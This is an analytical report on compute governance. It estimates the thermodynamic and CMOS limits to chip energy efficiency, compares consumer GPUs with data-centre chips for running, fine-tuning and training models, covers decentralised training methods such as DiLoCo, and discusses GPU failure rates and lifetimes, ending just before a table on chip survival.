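A chip turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat. The number of operations it performs per joule (one watt for one second) therefore limits how fast it can run without overheating and, because electricity costs money, how cheap computation can get. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. Reaching that efficiency would take one or two decades at recent rates, so the limit would do little to help a control that has to last until 2045.

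### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that a computer can't erase information for free. Suppose a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

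minimum energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists first measured the heat from a single erased bit in 2012. Even in theory, a computer reaches the minimum only by erasing the bit extremely slowly.

Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the circuit keeps no record of which one did. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that one 8-bit operation must erase at least about ten bits, which takes a minimum of 2.9 × 10^-20 joules.

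Nvidia says its Rubin chip peaks at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the chip's power rating as 2,300 watts. Dividing power by speed gives about 1.3 × 10^-13 joules per operation, more than four million times Landauer's minimum.

### Why real chips use so much more

Nearly all chips use a type of circuit called CMOS, which represents a 1 by charging a transistor and the wire attached to it. When the 1 changes back to a 0, the circuit drains the charge and the stored energy becomes heat. The table gives rough energy figures from Ho and colleagues, in femtojoules (10^-15 joules), next to Landauer's minimum for one bit.

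| What the chip does | Energy (femtojoules) | Multiple of *kT* ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks current through one transistor during a switch | 0.001 | 350 |
| Switches one logic gate | 0.1–100 | 35,000–35 million |
| Performs one 16-bit operation | 150 | 50 million |
| Sends one bit across the chip | 600 | 200 million |
| Reads or writes one bit in external memory | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Sends one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 | 350 million–3.5 billion |

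Moving data requires far more energy than arithmetic. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes over 500 times as much energy as the operation that uses it, so designers try to use each number many times before fetching another. An H100 at its peak uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, and only about a fifth of that goes to arithmetic.

Wires have come to account for a larger share of a chip's energy use as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did in 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

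A chip also needs a margin against errors, because random thermal motion can flip a bit. In a simple estimate, the chance of a flip on each cycle is about e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier between 0 and 1. If *E* is only Landauer's minimum, *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half. If *E* is 60 *kT*, nearly 90 times that minimum, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion cycles per second would make an error about every nine days.

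### An estimate for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues add up the two costs they expect to matter most in a highly optimised chip:

energy per operation = (*Q* × *N*) + (*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²).

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors, where *Q* is the energy of one switch and *N* is the number of switches per operation. The second part is the energy used to charge wires, where *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes per volt), *L* is the average length of wire per switch, and *V* is the supply voltage. They assume that the number of wires charged equals the number of transistors switched.

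Each quantity in the estimate has a range. The range for *N* is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers, which needs roughly 300 transistors. The low end is 30, because only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle. The high end is 3,000, because real chips need many more transistors for control and reliability. The supply voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in 2023 chips. At the middle of all the ranges, wires and transistors use about the same amount of energy.

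The estimate can ignore leakage, because a chip the size of the H100 leaks only about a hundredth of a watt when built with newer transistors, whose channels are shaped like upright fins. With an older type of transistor, it would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's rated power.

Drawing random values from the ranges many times gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the bit width, as it does in simple multiplication, so a 16-bit operation costs 16 times as much. That puts the 16-bit ceiling at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100, a 207-fold difference. They read this as a 50% chance that efficiency will stop improving before it has risen another 207-fold. (They give *kT* ln 2 as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is really *kT*, but their ranges are so wide that this hardly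 matters.)

Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Forethought adopts their estimate for conventional chips and thinks there is room for about a millionfold improvement if technology approaches Landauer's limit.

### How many years are left

A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the energy efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every three years, and at that rate the gain would take about 23 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled about every two years, which would shorten this to under 16 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the efficiency of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs at 16-bit precision doubled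 every 1.57 years, which would shorten it to 12 years.

Rubin provides a newer starting point. The table uses its speeds without the bonus for skipping zeros, and the 2,300-watt rating.

| Number width | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Room left | Years at a doubling every 3 years | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170-fold | 22 | 15 |
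| 8 bits | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150-fold | 22 | 15 |
| 4 bits | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310-fold | 25 | 17 |

On these figures, conventional chips would reach the central estimate between about 2041 and 2051. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100, which Nvidia announced four years before Rubin went into full production. At 8 bits, it is about 2.7 times as efficient, a doubling every 2.8 years. A doubling every three years looks like the better guide because Nvidia has been designing its chips around numbers with fewer bits, and the fastest historical trends include one-off gains such as tensor cores.

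Progress could slow well before it reaches the physical limit. The optimistic end of the estimate assumes that the spacing between transistor gates could fall from 48 nanometres to 2.5, but an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects a fall to only 38 by 2037. Memory also slows progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt took almost four years to double.

The rest of the data centre has to become more efficient too. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If GPUs became 200 times as efficient and everything else used as much energy per operation as before, total energy per operation would fall by only about 40%. Cooling would need less power because the chips would give off less heat, but networks and other processors wouldn't improve automatically.

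A limit on operations per joule doesn't limit how much useful work a developer gets from each operation, so performance per watt can rise without a new kind of circuit. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that software improvements raised performance per watt by up to five times in a single month on one model, DeepSeek V4. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports more AI work per unit of power from a chip OpenAI designed specifically for running models.

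### Reversible computing

In their estimate, Ho and colleagues assume that a chip loses the energy it stores as heat. Adiabatic circuits return some of that energy to the power supply by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. If each voltage change takes a time *t*, the loss is roughly (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*², where *R* is the resistance of the path and *C* is here the capacitance of the whole circuit node. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth.

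To get below Landauer's limit, the circuit also has to avoid erasing information, by keeping enough of it to work backwards from outputs to inputs. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, reports that they need extra signal lines, produce unwanted outputs, and take additional steps to undo intermediate results. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, thinks the benefits justify this overhead. In a talk titled *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2021) called it the only future for general digital computing, because the conventional approach is nearing hard thermodynamic limits.

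Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Leading conventional chips improve by roughly as much in a year. eeNews Europe reports that Vaire's first chip used an old 22-nanometre process and deliberately simple logic, such as adders. Most of the engineering effort went into the circuit that recycles the energy.

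Other results are more impressive, but they come from calculations and simulations. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) calculates that a different design could recycle 29/30 of its energy on each clock cycle. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated adiabatic circuits in a 16-nanometre process, somewhat finer than Ice River's. A realistic power supply changed the simplest gate's energy use by less than 2% at 3 billion cycles per second, but the simulations also revealed a previously unreported source of energy loss.

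FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain in energy efficiency and reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Outside engineers who spoke to Science News were more cautious. One said Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, and another expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

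The trade-off between speed and energy may further delay reversible computing. AI suits reversible chips because many slow ones can share the work (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If each chip runs at a tenth of the speed, a developer needs ten times as many chips to do the same work on about a tenth of the energy. This raises the total cost as long as a chip costs far more than the electricity it uses, so reversible computing will probably have to wait until chips are much cheaper. It could also complicate controls, because a threshold on the speed of each chip might miss a large cluster of slow ones.

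### Analogue circuits, light and extreme cold

Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents instead of strings of bits. In an in-memory design, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. The circuit thus multiplies and adds without moving the weights. Noise limits its precision, and converting signals to and from digital form takes energy. Researchers have built working test chips, but the accelerators that AI companies buy in bulk are still digital.

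Some of those digital chips do keep data closer to the arithmetic circuits. Hashrate Index lists Nvidia's Groq 3 chip with about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read at 80 terabytes per second, compared with 22 for Rubin's high-bandwidth memory. But that memory is small enough that a model that fills 200 gigabytes would need about 400 of these chips.

Light can carry data without charging a long wire. Hashrate Index reports that a network switch in the Rubin platform already has its optical parts in the same package as the chip. This makes optics the furthest along of the alternatives, though only for communication. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* calls optics the most promising candidate to replace conventional chips, because one light path can carry many signals at once. It is sceptical of superconducting chips and argues that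 reversible computing makes more sense in space than on Earth.

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance but have to be extremely cold. At 4.5 kelvins, Landauer's minimum is about 67 times lower than at room temperature. Cooling doesn't lower the total minimum, though, because even a perfect refrigerator needs about 66 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. Adding the joule the circuit used brings the total to about 67, which exactly cancels the reduction. Any net saving has to come from the circuits wasting less energy in other ways.

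Snowcap Compute, an American startup, expects its superconducting chips to deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of 2025, counting the power used for cooling. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that the company planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. eeNews Europe describes a possible system with a 50-watt processor and 100-watt cooling. Those numbers can't be right if the processor gives off all 50 watts at 4.5 kelvins, because even a perfect refrigerator would then need about 3,300 watts.

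None of these alternatives has yet beaten a leading AI chip at training a large model. But if transformative AI takes decades, they have that long to improve, and a government that relied on the efficiency ceiling would be assuming that none of them will get past it.

### What a ceiling would mean for controls

Ho and colleagues point out that if electricity prices stay flat, an efficiency limit caps how much computation a fixed budget can buy, however cheap chips become. They estimate that the electricity an H100 uses over five years costs about a tenth of the chip's purchase price. If the hardware became free and efficiency rose 207-fold, the same work would cost about 2,300 times less than it did on an H100 in 2023. The minimum cost of a training run that once cost $100 million would then be about $44,000.

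This limit rules out the most extreme projections. Growth of 49% a year would cut the cost of the run to $640 after 30 years, and Cotra's millionfold fall in the price of computation is also well beyond the limit. Both would need numbers with fewer bits, cheaper electricity or a new kind of chip. But the more plausible 20-year range of $250,000 to $6 million is entirely above the cost floor.

The next table shows how much power a year-long training run would draw if it used 16-bit numbers and its chips ran at their peak. Real runs would draw more.

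| Operations in the run | With H100s | At the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues) | 23 kilowatts | 110 watts |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 450 kilowatts | 2.2 kilowatts |
| 10^27 | 23 megawatts | 110 kilowatts |
| 10^30 | 23 gigawatts | 110 megawatts |

If chips reached the efficiency ceiling, a machine could break the treaty's limit while using about as much power as a bright incandescent light bulb. Physical limits would therefore do almost nothing to control capabilities that today's models already have. They would do much more to keep a run of 10^30 operations visible, since even the best conventional chips would need as much power as a large data centre.

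A ceiling on energy efficiency also doesn't limit how many chips the world can make. Forethought estimates that AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy as it did in early 2025 without leaving Earth, by taking a larger share of electricity and capturing far more sunlight. Epoch AI put the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, so part of that increase has probably happened already. Chips could keep getting cheaper too, as chipmakers paid off their equipment and competition reduced margins.

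The limit might affect the largest developers first. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI is already constrained by data-centre power rather than by its budget. If efficiency stopped improving, such a company could double its computation only by doubling its power supply, while a university with a small cluster could keep buying more chips as they got cheaper, so the gap between them might narrow. Efficiency gains would no longer make a cap on training runs harder to maintain, but existing chips would keep working and new ones could still get cheaper.

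## Whether consumer hardware can replace data-centre hardware

Cheaper chips are a bigger problem for compute controls if consumer chips can do the same work as data-centre chips. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. An H100 costs about twelve times as much. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* gives the card's speed as 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, while Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion for the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory.

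These two figures aren't comparable. The gaming card's speed is for 4-bit numbers and the H200's is for 16-bit ones, and both include the speedup from skipping zeros. The table corrects for this and adds the newer B300. It combines Nvidia's specifications with bandwidth from Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123*, gaming-card speeds from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* and B300 figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

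| | RTX 5090 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 210 trillion | 990 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | 1,680 trillion | none listed | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB (268 usable) |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,100 W |

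The B300 is about 11 times as fast as the RTX 5090 gaming card at 16-bit arithmetic and has 9 times the memory, but only 4.5 times the memory bandwidth. The biggest difference is in how the chips connect to each other. Nvidia leaves its fast connection, NVLink, off the RTX 5090, so several cards in one computer have to communicate through the ordinary PCIe slots.

The gaming card offers about 2.5 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the H100, and almost five times as much memory. If people could combine gaming cards as easily as data-centre chips, they would have little reason to buy data-centre chips.

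### Why a fast chip can write slowly

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token the chip has to multiply intermediate results by the model's weights, and it has to fetch those weights from memory. It can't keep them next to the arithmetic circuits, because the RTX 5090 has only 96 megabytes of cache, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. The next token depends on the last one, so the chip then has to read the weights all over again. For a single user, this sets a limit:

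tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. If it uses every parameter for each token, an RTX 5090 can produce at most 112 tokens per second, an H200 300 and a B300 500. Each parameter needs about one multiplication and one addition, or 64 billion operations per token in total. The RTX 5090's peak 4-bit arithmetic speed would be enough for 26,000 tokens per second, so at 112 more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is unused.

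Data centres get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads a weight and uses it for every user's next token before reading another. But each conversation needs its own store of intermediate results, called a KV cache, which Epoch AI assumes takes about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. With the 32-billion-parameter model loaded, a gaming card has room for one such conversation and a B300 for about 35. Because the chip has to read the caches as well as the weights, the gaming card can generate at most about 78 tokens per second across all conversations, and the B300 about 1,070.

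That is a 14-fold difference, roughly in line with the difference in price. The data-centre chip is therefore little better value for a model that fits on one gaming card. Anyone who wants to serve more people can buy more gaming cards, and the slow links between them don't matter because each card works independently.

### A model that doesn't fit

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest model with published weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Most of the model consists of 896 "experts" in each layer, and a small routing network picks 16 of them per token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the arithmetic and the number of weights read for each token. It doesn't reduce the memory needed by much, because the next token may use different experts.

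*Inference for Reasoning Models* shows the same thing on a smaller scale. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token with an ordinary model of 4 billion. Their scores on a set of school mathematics problems were almost equal. But the mixture-of-experts model took up about 70 gigabytes to the other's 17, and produced text at about a third of the speed. (The two models differ in other ways too, so the design may not explain the whole gap.)

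At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s, or of five B300s if all 288 gigabytes on each were usable. SemiAnalysis puts the usable memory at 268 gigabytes, which raises the number of B300s to six. These counts leave little room for users' conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for a popular program that runs language models, gives eight chips of the B300 class as the minimum, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips for serving the model efficiently. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, but their combined 1.28 terabytes is slightly too little to hold the model.

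The 44 gaming cards would cost about $110,000 at the 2025 price. Six B300s would cost $240,000 if each sold for $40,000, the top of the range for the B200. The gaming cards would draw about 25 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the B300s, but would have more combined memory bandwidth, at 79 terabytes per second compared with 48. Whether their owner could use that bandwidth depends on how the cards share the work.

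The simplest way to split the model across cards is to give each card two or three of its 93 layers. Each token then passes from card to card, and only one card works on it at a time. The 52 gigabytes needed for each token are therefore read at the speed of a single card, which limits one user to about 34 tokens per second, still faster than most people read.

The alternative is to split every layer across all the cards, so that they read at the same time. In theory this allows 1,500 tokens per second. But the cards have to combine their results at least once per layer, which means at least 93 times per token. If each exchange takes a tenth of a millisecond, the exchanges alone limit the speed to about 108 tokens per second. If the cards are in different homes and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, one token takes almost two seconds. NVLink is valuable partly because it makes these exchanges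 fast.

Someone willing to wait could also run the model on one gaming card. They would keep the weights in 1.5 terabytes of ordinary server memory and send the ones each token needs over the PCIe connection, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. This setup would generate slightly more than one token per second. An answer of 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI gives as an average length for some reasoning models, would take four and a half hours. That is fast enough to get an answer to a dangerous question, but an agent that needed a million tokens to break into a network would take over nine days.

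Nvidia could also sell gaming cards with more memory. Chips and Cheese notes that the RTX 5090 uses the same chip as the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 gigabytes, and fifteen of those professional cards would hold Kimi K3. So the amount of memory on a gaming card is partly a commercial decision. Nvidia has a reason to keep it low, since gaming cards with more memory would compete with its more expensive products, but a rival might not have that reason.

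### Slow progress in memory

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, chips become about 130 times as fast in ten years but have only about 8 times the memory and bandwidth.

This holds back both kinds of hardware, but it hurts a home user more, because a data centre can serve many people each time it reads the weights and can pool the memory of many chips. Memory bandwidth has also grown faster on data-centre chips. The bandwidth of HBM, the type they use, grew 27% a year, while that of GDDR, the type on gaming cards, grew about 13%. If both rates continued, the ratio of a data-centre chip's bandwidth to a gaming card's would double about every six years. A single generation can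 differ greatly from the trend, however. According to preliminary figures from Nvidia, Rubin has almost three times the B300's bandwidth but no more memory.

HBM's advantage nearly disappears when Del Sozzo and colleagues divide by price. Across both types, memory size per dollar grew only 9–11% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5–8%, so data-centre buyers got better memory mostly by paying more for it.

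These rates make a large model harder to run at home than the price of arithmetic suggests. At 9–11% a year, the memory for Kimi K3 would still cost about $13,000–$20,000 after 20 years, down from $110,000. At 41% a year, the price of arithmetic would fall more than 900-fold in the same time. The memory figures could change, since they come from the launch prices of chips that Nvidia designed mainly for speed. If millions of people wanted to run large models at home, manufacturers would have a reason to build slower chips with more memory, although the current memory shortage is pushing prices up.

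### Better models on the same card

Home users don't need to run the largest model if a small one can do what they need. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models overall. It allowed up to 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, stored at about 4 bits each. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured how far apart in time the lines were.

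| Measure | Average lag of gaming-card models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. Small models were also improving faster than the leading models on LM Arena.

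Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI also assumed short conversations. If a model writes 20,000 tokens before answering, the KV cache grows to about 15 gibibytes and the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 drops from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion.

More recent scores suggest that the lag was still about ten months in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's general capability index. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3. A single pair of models is weak evidence, and the hosted version of Qwen that Epoch AI tested may perform better than one compressed to fit on a gaming card.

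Hardware explains little of this progress. The RTX 4090 came out in 2022 with 24 gigabytes, so the best gaming card gained only a third more memory in over two years. Small models caught up because developers used data-centre hardware to train them better, often with the help of larger models. A treaty that stopped the training of stronger models would therefore also slow improvement in the models people can run at home, even if it didn't restrict gaming cards. But chip controls can do almost nothing about small models whose weights are already public.

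### Open models and home users

Open models are closer to the frontier when their size is not limited. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The capability gap was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 roughly fits this pattern. The newsletter writer scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for it on Epoch AI's index and placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). That gap is measured from when American models first reached K3's level. A regulator preparing for a new capability would rather know how long others will take to match today's best model, which can be longer. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need 9 to 11 months after April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released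 to a limited group that month.

The four-month lag applies to people with access to a server, since K3 is 70 times the size limit Epoch AI uses for gaming cards. A government worried about companies and criminal groups should plan around the lag of open models in general, because these groups can spend a few hundred thousand dollars on hardware or rent it from a cloud company. For individuals at home, six to twelve months is the better estimate.

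Data centres also keep an advantage in how many copies of a model they can run. A gaming card can run one copy of a small model, or perhaps a few. Running 100,000 copies at once, for fraud or automated research, would take thousands of B300s or tens of thousands of gaming cards. Controls on large clusters can still limit such use after the model has become available to everyone.

### Fine-tuning at home

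Fine-tuning is often only slightly harder than running a model. Ordinary training, though, needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to store the weight, the latest correction to it and several running averages. An RTX 5090 could therefore train a model of at most about 2 billion parameters this way.

A common way to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning is to store the original weights at 4 bits, keep them fixed, and train a small set of additional weights. This takes not much more memory than running the model. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model this way on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

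The amount of computation is manageable too. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. An RTX 5090 running at 30% of its peak could finish in three and a half days. Fine-tuning on this scale may be enough to remove a published model's safeguards or train it on specialist material, and neither the purchase nor the electricity bill would stand out.

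The shortcut works best for adapting abilities the model already has. Teaching a small model a difficult new skill by reinforcement learning takes much more computation, because the model has to attempt a task many times and learn from the results. A gaming card generates these attempts slowly for the same reason that it can serve only one or two long conversations at once.

### Training a frontier model on gaming cards

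Training makes good use of a gaming card's speed, since the card can process thousands of tokens each time it reads a weight. Reproducing GPT-4's training run in three months would take about 40,000 RTX 5090s running at 30% of their peak speed. They would cost about $100 million, less than half the price of the 8,500 H100s that could do the same work.

Such a cluster would be no easier to hide, because someone would have to buy 40,000 cards and supply them with about 23 megawatts of power. The cards would probably run at well below 30% of their peak performance, because a large model has to be split across many cards that constantly exchange data. Just holding a model the size of Kimi K3 during ordinary training would take 45 terabytes of memory, which is the capacity of 1,400 gaming cards.

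Smaller runs are a more realistic threat. About 500 RTX 5090s could perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit on training, in a year. They would cost around $1.3 million and draw 290 kilowatts. A cluster of that size could run in a warehouse instead of a data centre, and an inspector might well miss it.

### Training across slow links

A developer could avoid building a large site by spreading the work over many small ones. In the usual method, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the sites average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. For a model of 10 billion parameters, the corrections take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H200's NVLink could carry that in about 22 milliseconds, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need almost half an hour at each of many thousands of steps.

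In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for perhaps 500 steps, and the copies drift apart. The sites then share only the total change since the last exchange. They average these changes, apply the result to a common copy and resume training from that copy. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Compressing the changes to fewer bits cuts it further.

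In late 2024, the American startup Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The computers were on three continents and exchanged updates to the model every 100 steps. They spent 83% of the time computing and the rest mostly waiting, compared with 96% computing when all of them were in the United States. Infrequent exchanges can also make training less effective, because the sites work from outdated copies of the model between exchanges. This loss tends to grow with the number of sites.

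The March 2026 paper on Covenant-72B describes its training run as the largest of this kind. Participants in an open network trained the 72-billion-parameter model over slow links on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and its test results were competitive with those of models trained in one place with similar amounts of compute. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 5 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 12 times as many as Covenant-72B, and GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25, about 140 times as many.

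These methods are of limited use to owners of gaming cards. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites, but each site still has to hold a full copy of the model while training it. Covenant-72B needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory per site, which fits in one server with eight B200s but would take 36 RTX 5090s. Splitting a single copy across different homes would require the constant exchanges that DiLoCo avoids.

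People with small numbers of data-centre chips benefit much more. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. Twenty groups with sixteen each could finish in about six weeks if they lost no more time than INTELLECT-1 did, and each group would be within the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. The training run would still be illegal if it exceeded 10^24 operations, but inspectors would have to notice that twenty small clusters were working together. Network traffic might reveal this, though developers have good reason to keep reducing it.

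## How long AI chips last and where old ones go

A group that wants sixteen H100s can buy them used. The first owners of today's chips will replace them long before 2045. A control that covers only new chips would then miss a growing number of old ones, unless those stop working or become too expensive to run.

An AI chip has three lifetimes, which people often confuse. Its physical lifetime ends when it fails. Its economic lifetime ends when running it is no longer profitable. Its accounting lifetime is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts, which may differ from the other two.

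### When chips fail

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and found that reliability depended heavily on cooling. Cold air entered each cabinet from below, so the lowest GPUs lasted longest. Using the survival curves, Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of GPUs in the lowest of each cabinet's three cages survived three years. More than 90% of those at the bottom of that cage and more than 60% of those at the top survived six years.

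Titan's GPUs failed less often than expected until July 2015, when failures began to climb. At the peak, the machine was losing 12 GPUs a day, an annual rate of about 23%. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) attributes these failures to a manufacturing fault on the card, not on the chip itself. Nvidia no longer made the part, but the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, or 22%. The others were still working when the operators removed them or shut Titan down.

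People often quote a failure rate of 9% a year for AI chips. It comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta describes training a large model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of the stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 faults work out at about 9 per 100 chips per year.

But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has died, because many errors do no lasting damage. All the chips in such a run work in step, so an error on one can stop the other 16,383. If a memory cell produces an error that the chip can detect but not correct, the program usually crashes, and the chip then replaces the bad row of memory with a spare one. According to Crusoe's *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, every memory bank is built with spare rows for this purpose, and the repair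 lasts for the life of the GPU.

Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois, logged many GPU errors but replaced few GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counted 63,253 errors on its 848 older GPUs in a little over two years. One faulty GPU produced almost all the errors of the most common type, and only six GPUs had the kind of memory error that probably led staff to replace them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts physical replacements on Delta at 0.36% a year for A100s, the generation before the H100, and 0.82% for H100s. These rates are based on six replaced cards, and the chips were young and idle much of the time. Zeoli's figures for Summit, Titan's successor, are more reassuring about heavy use. Only 0.4% of its 27,756 GPUs had an uncorrectable memory error in five and a half years at more than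 80% utilisation.

Meta's interruption rate has fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 155 memory faults and 50 GPU arithmetic faults during a later run on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 3% a year. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement in arithmetic faults to fixes for specific problems and to quickly isolating faulty GPUs.

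The table shows how many chips would survive if they failed permanently at a constant rate.

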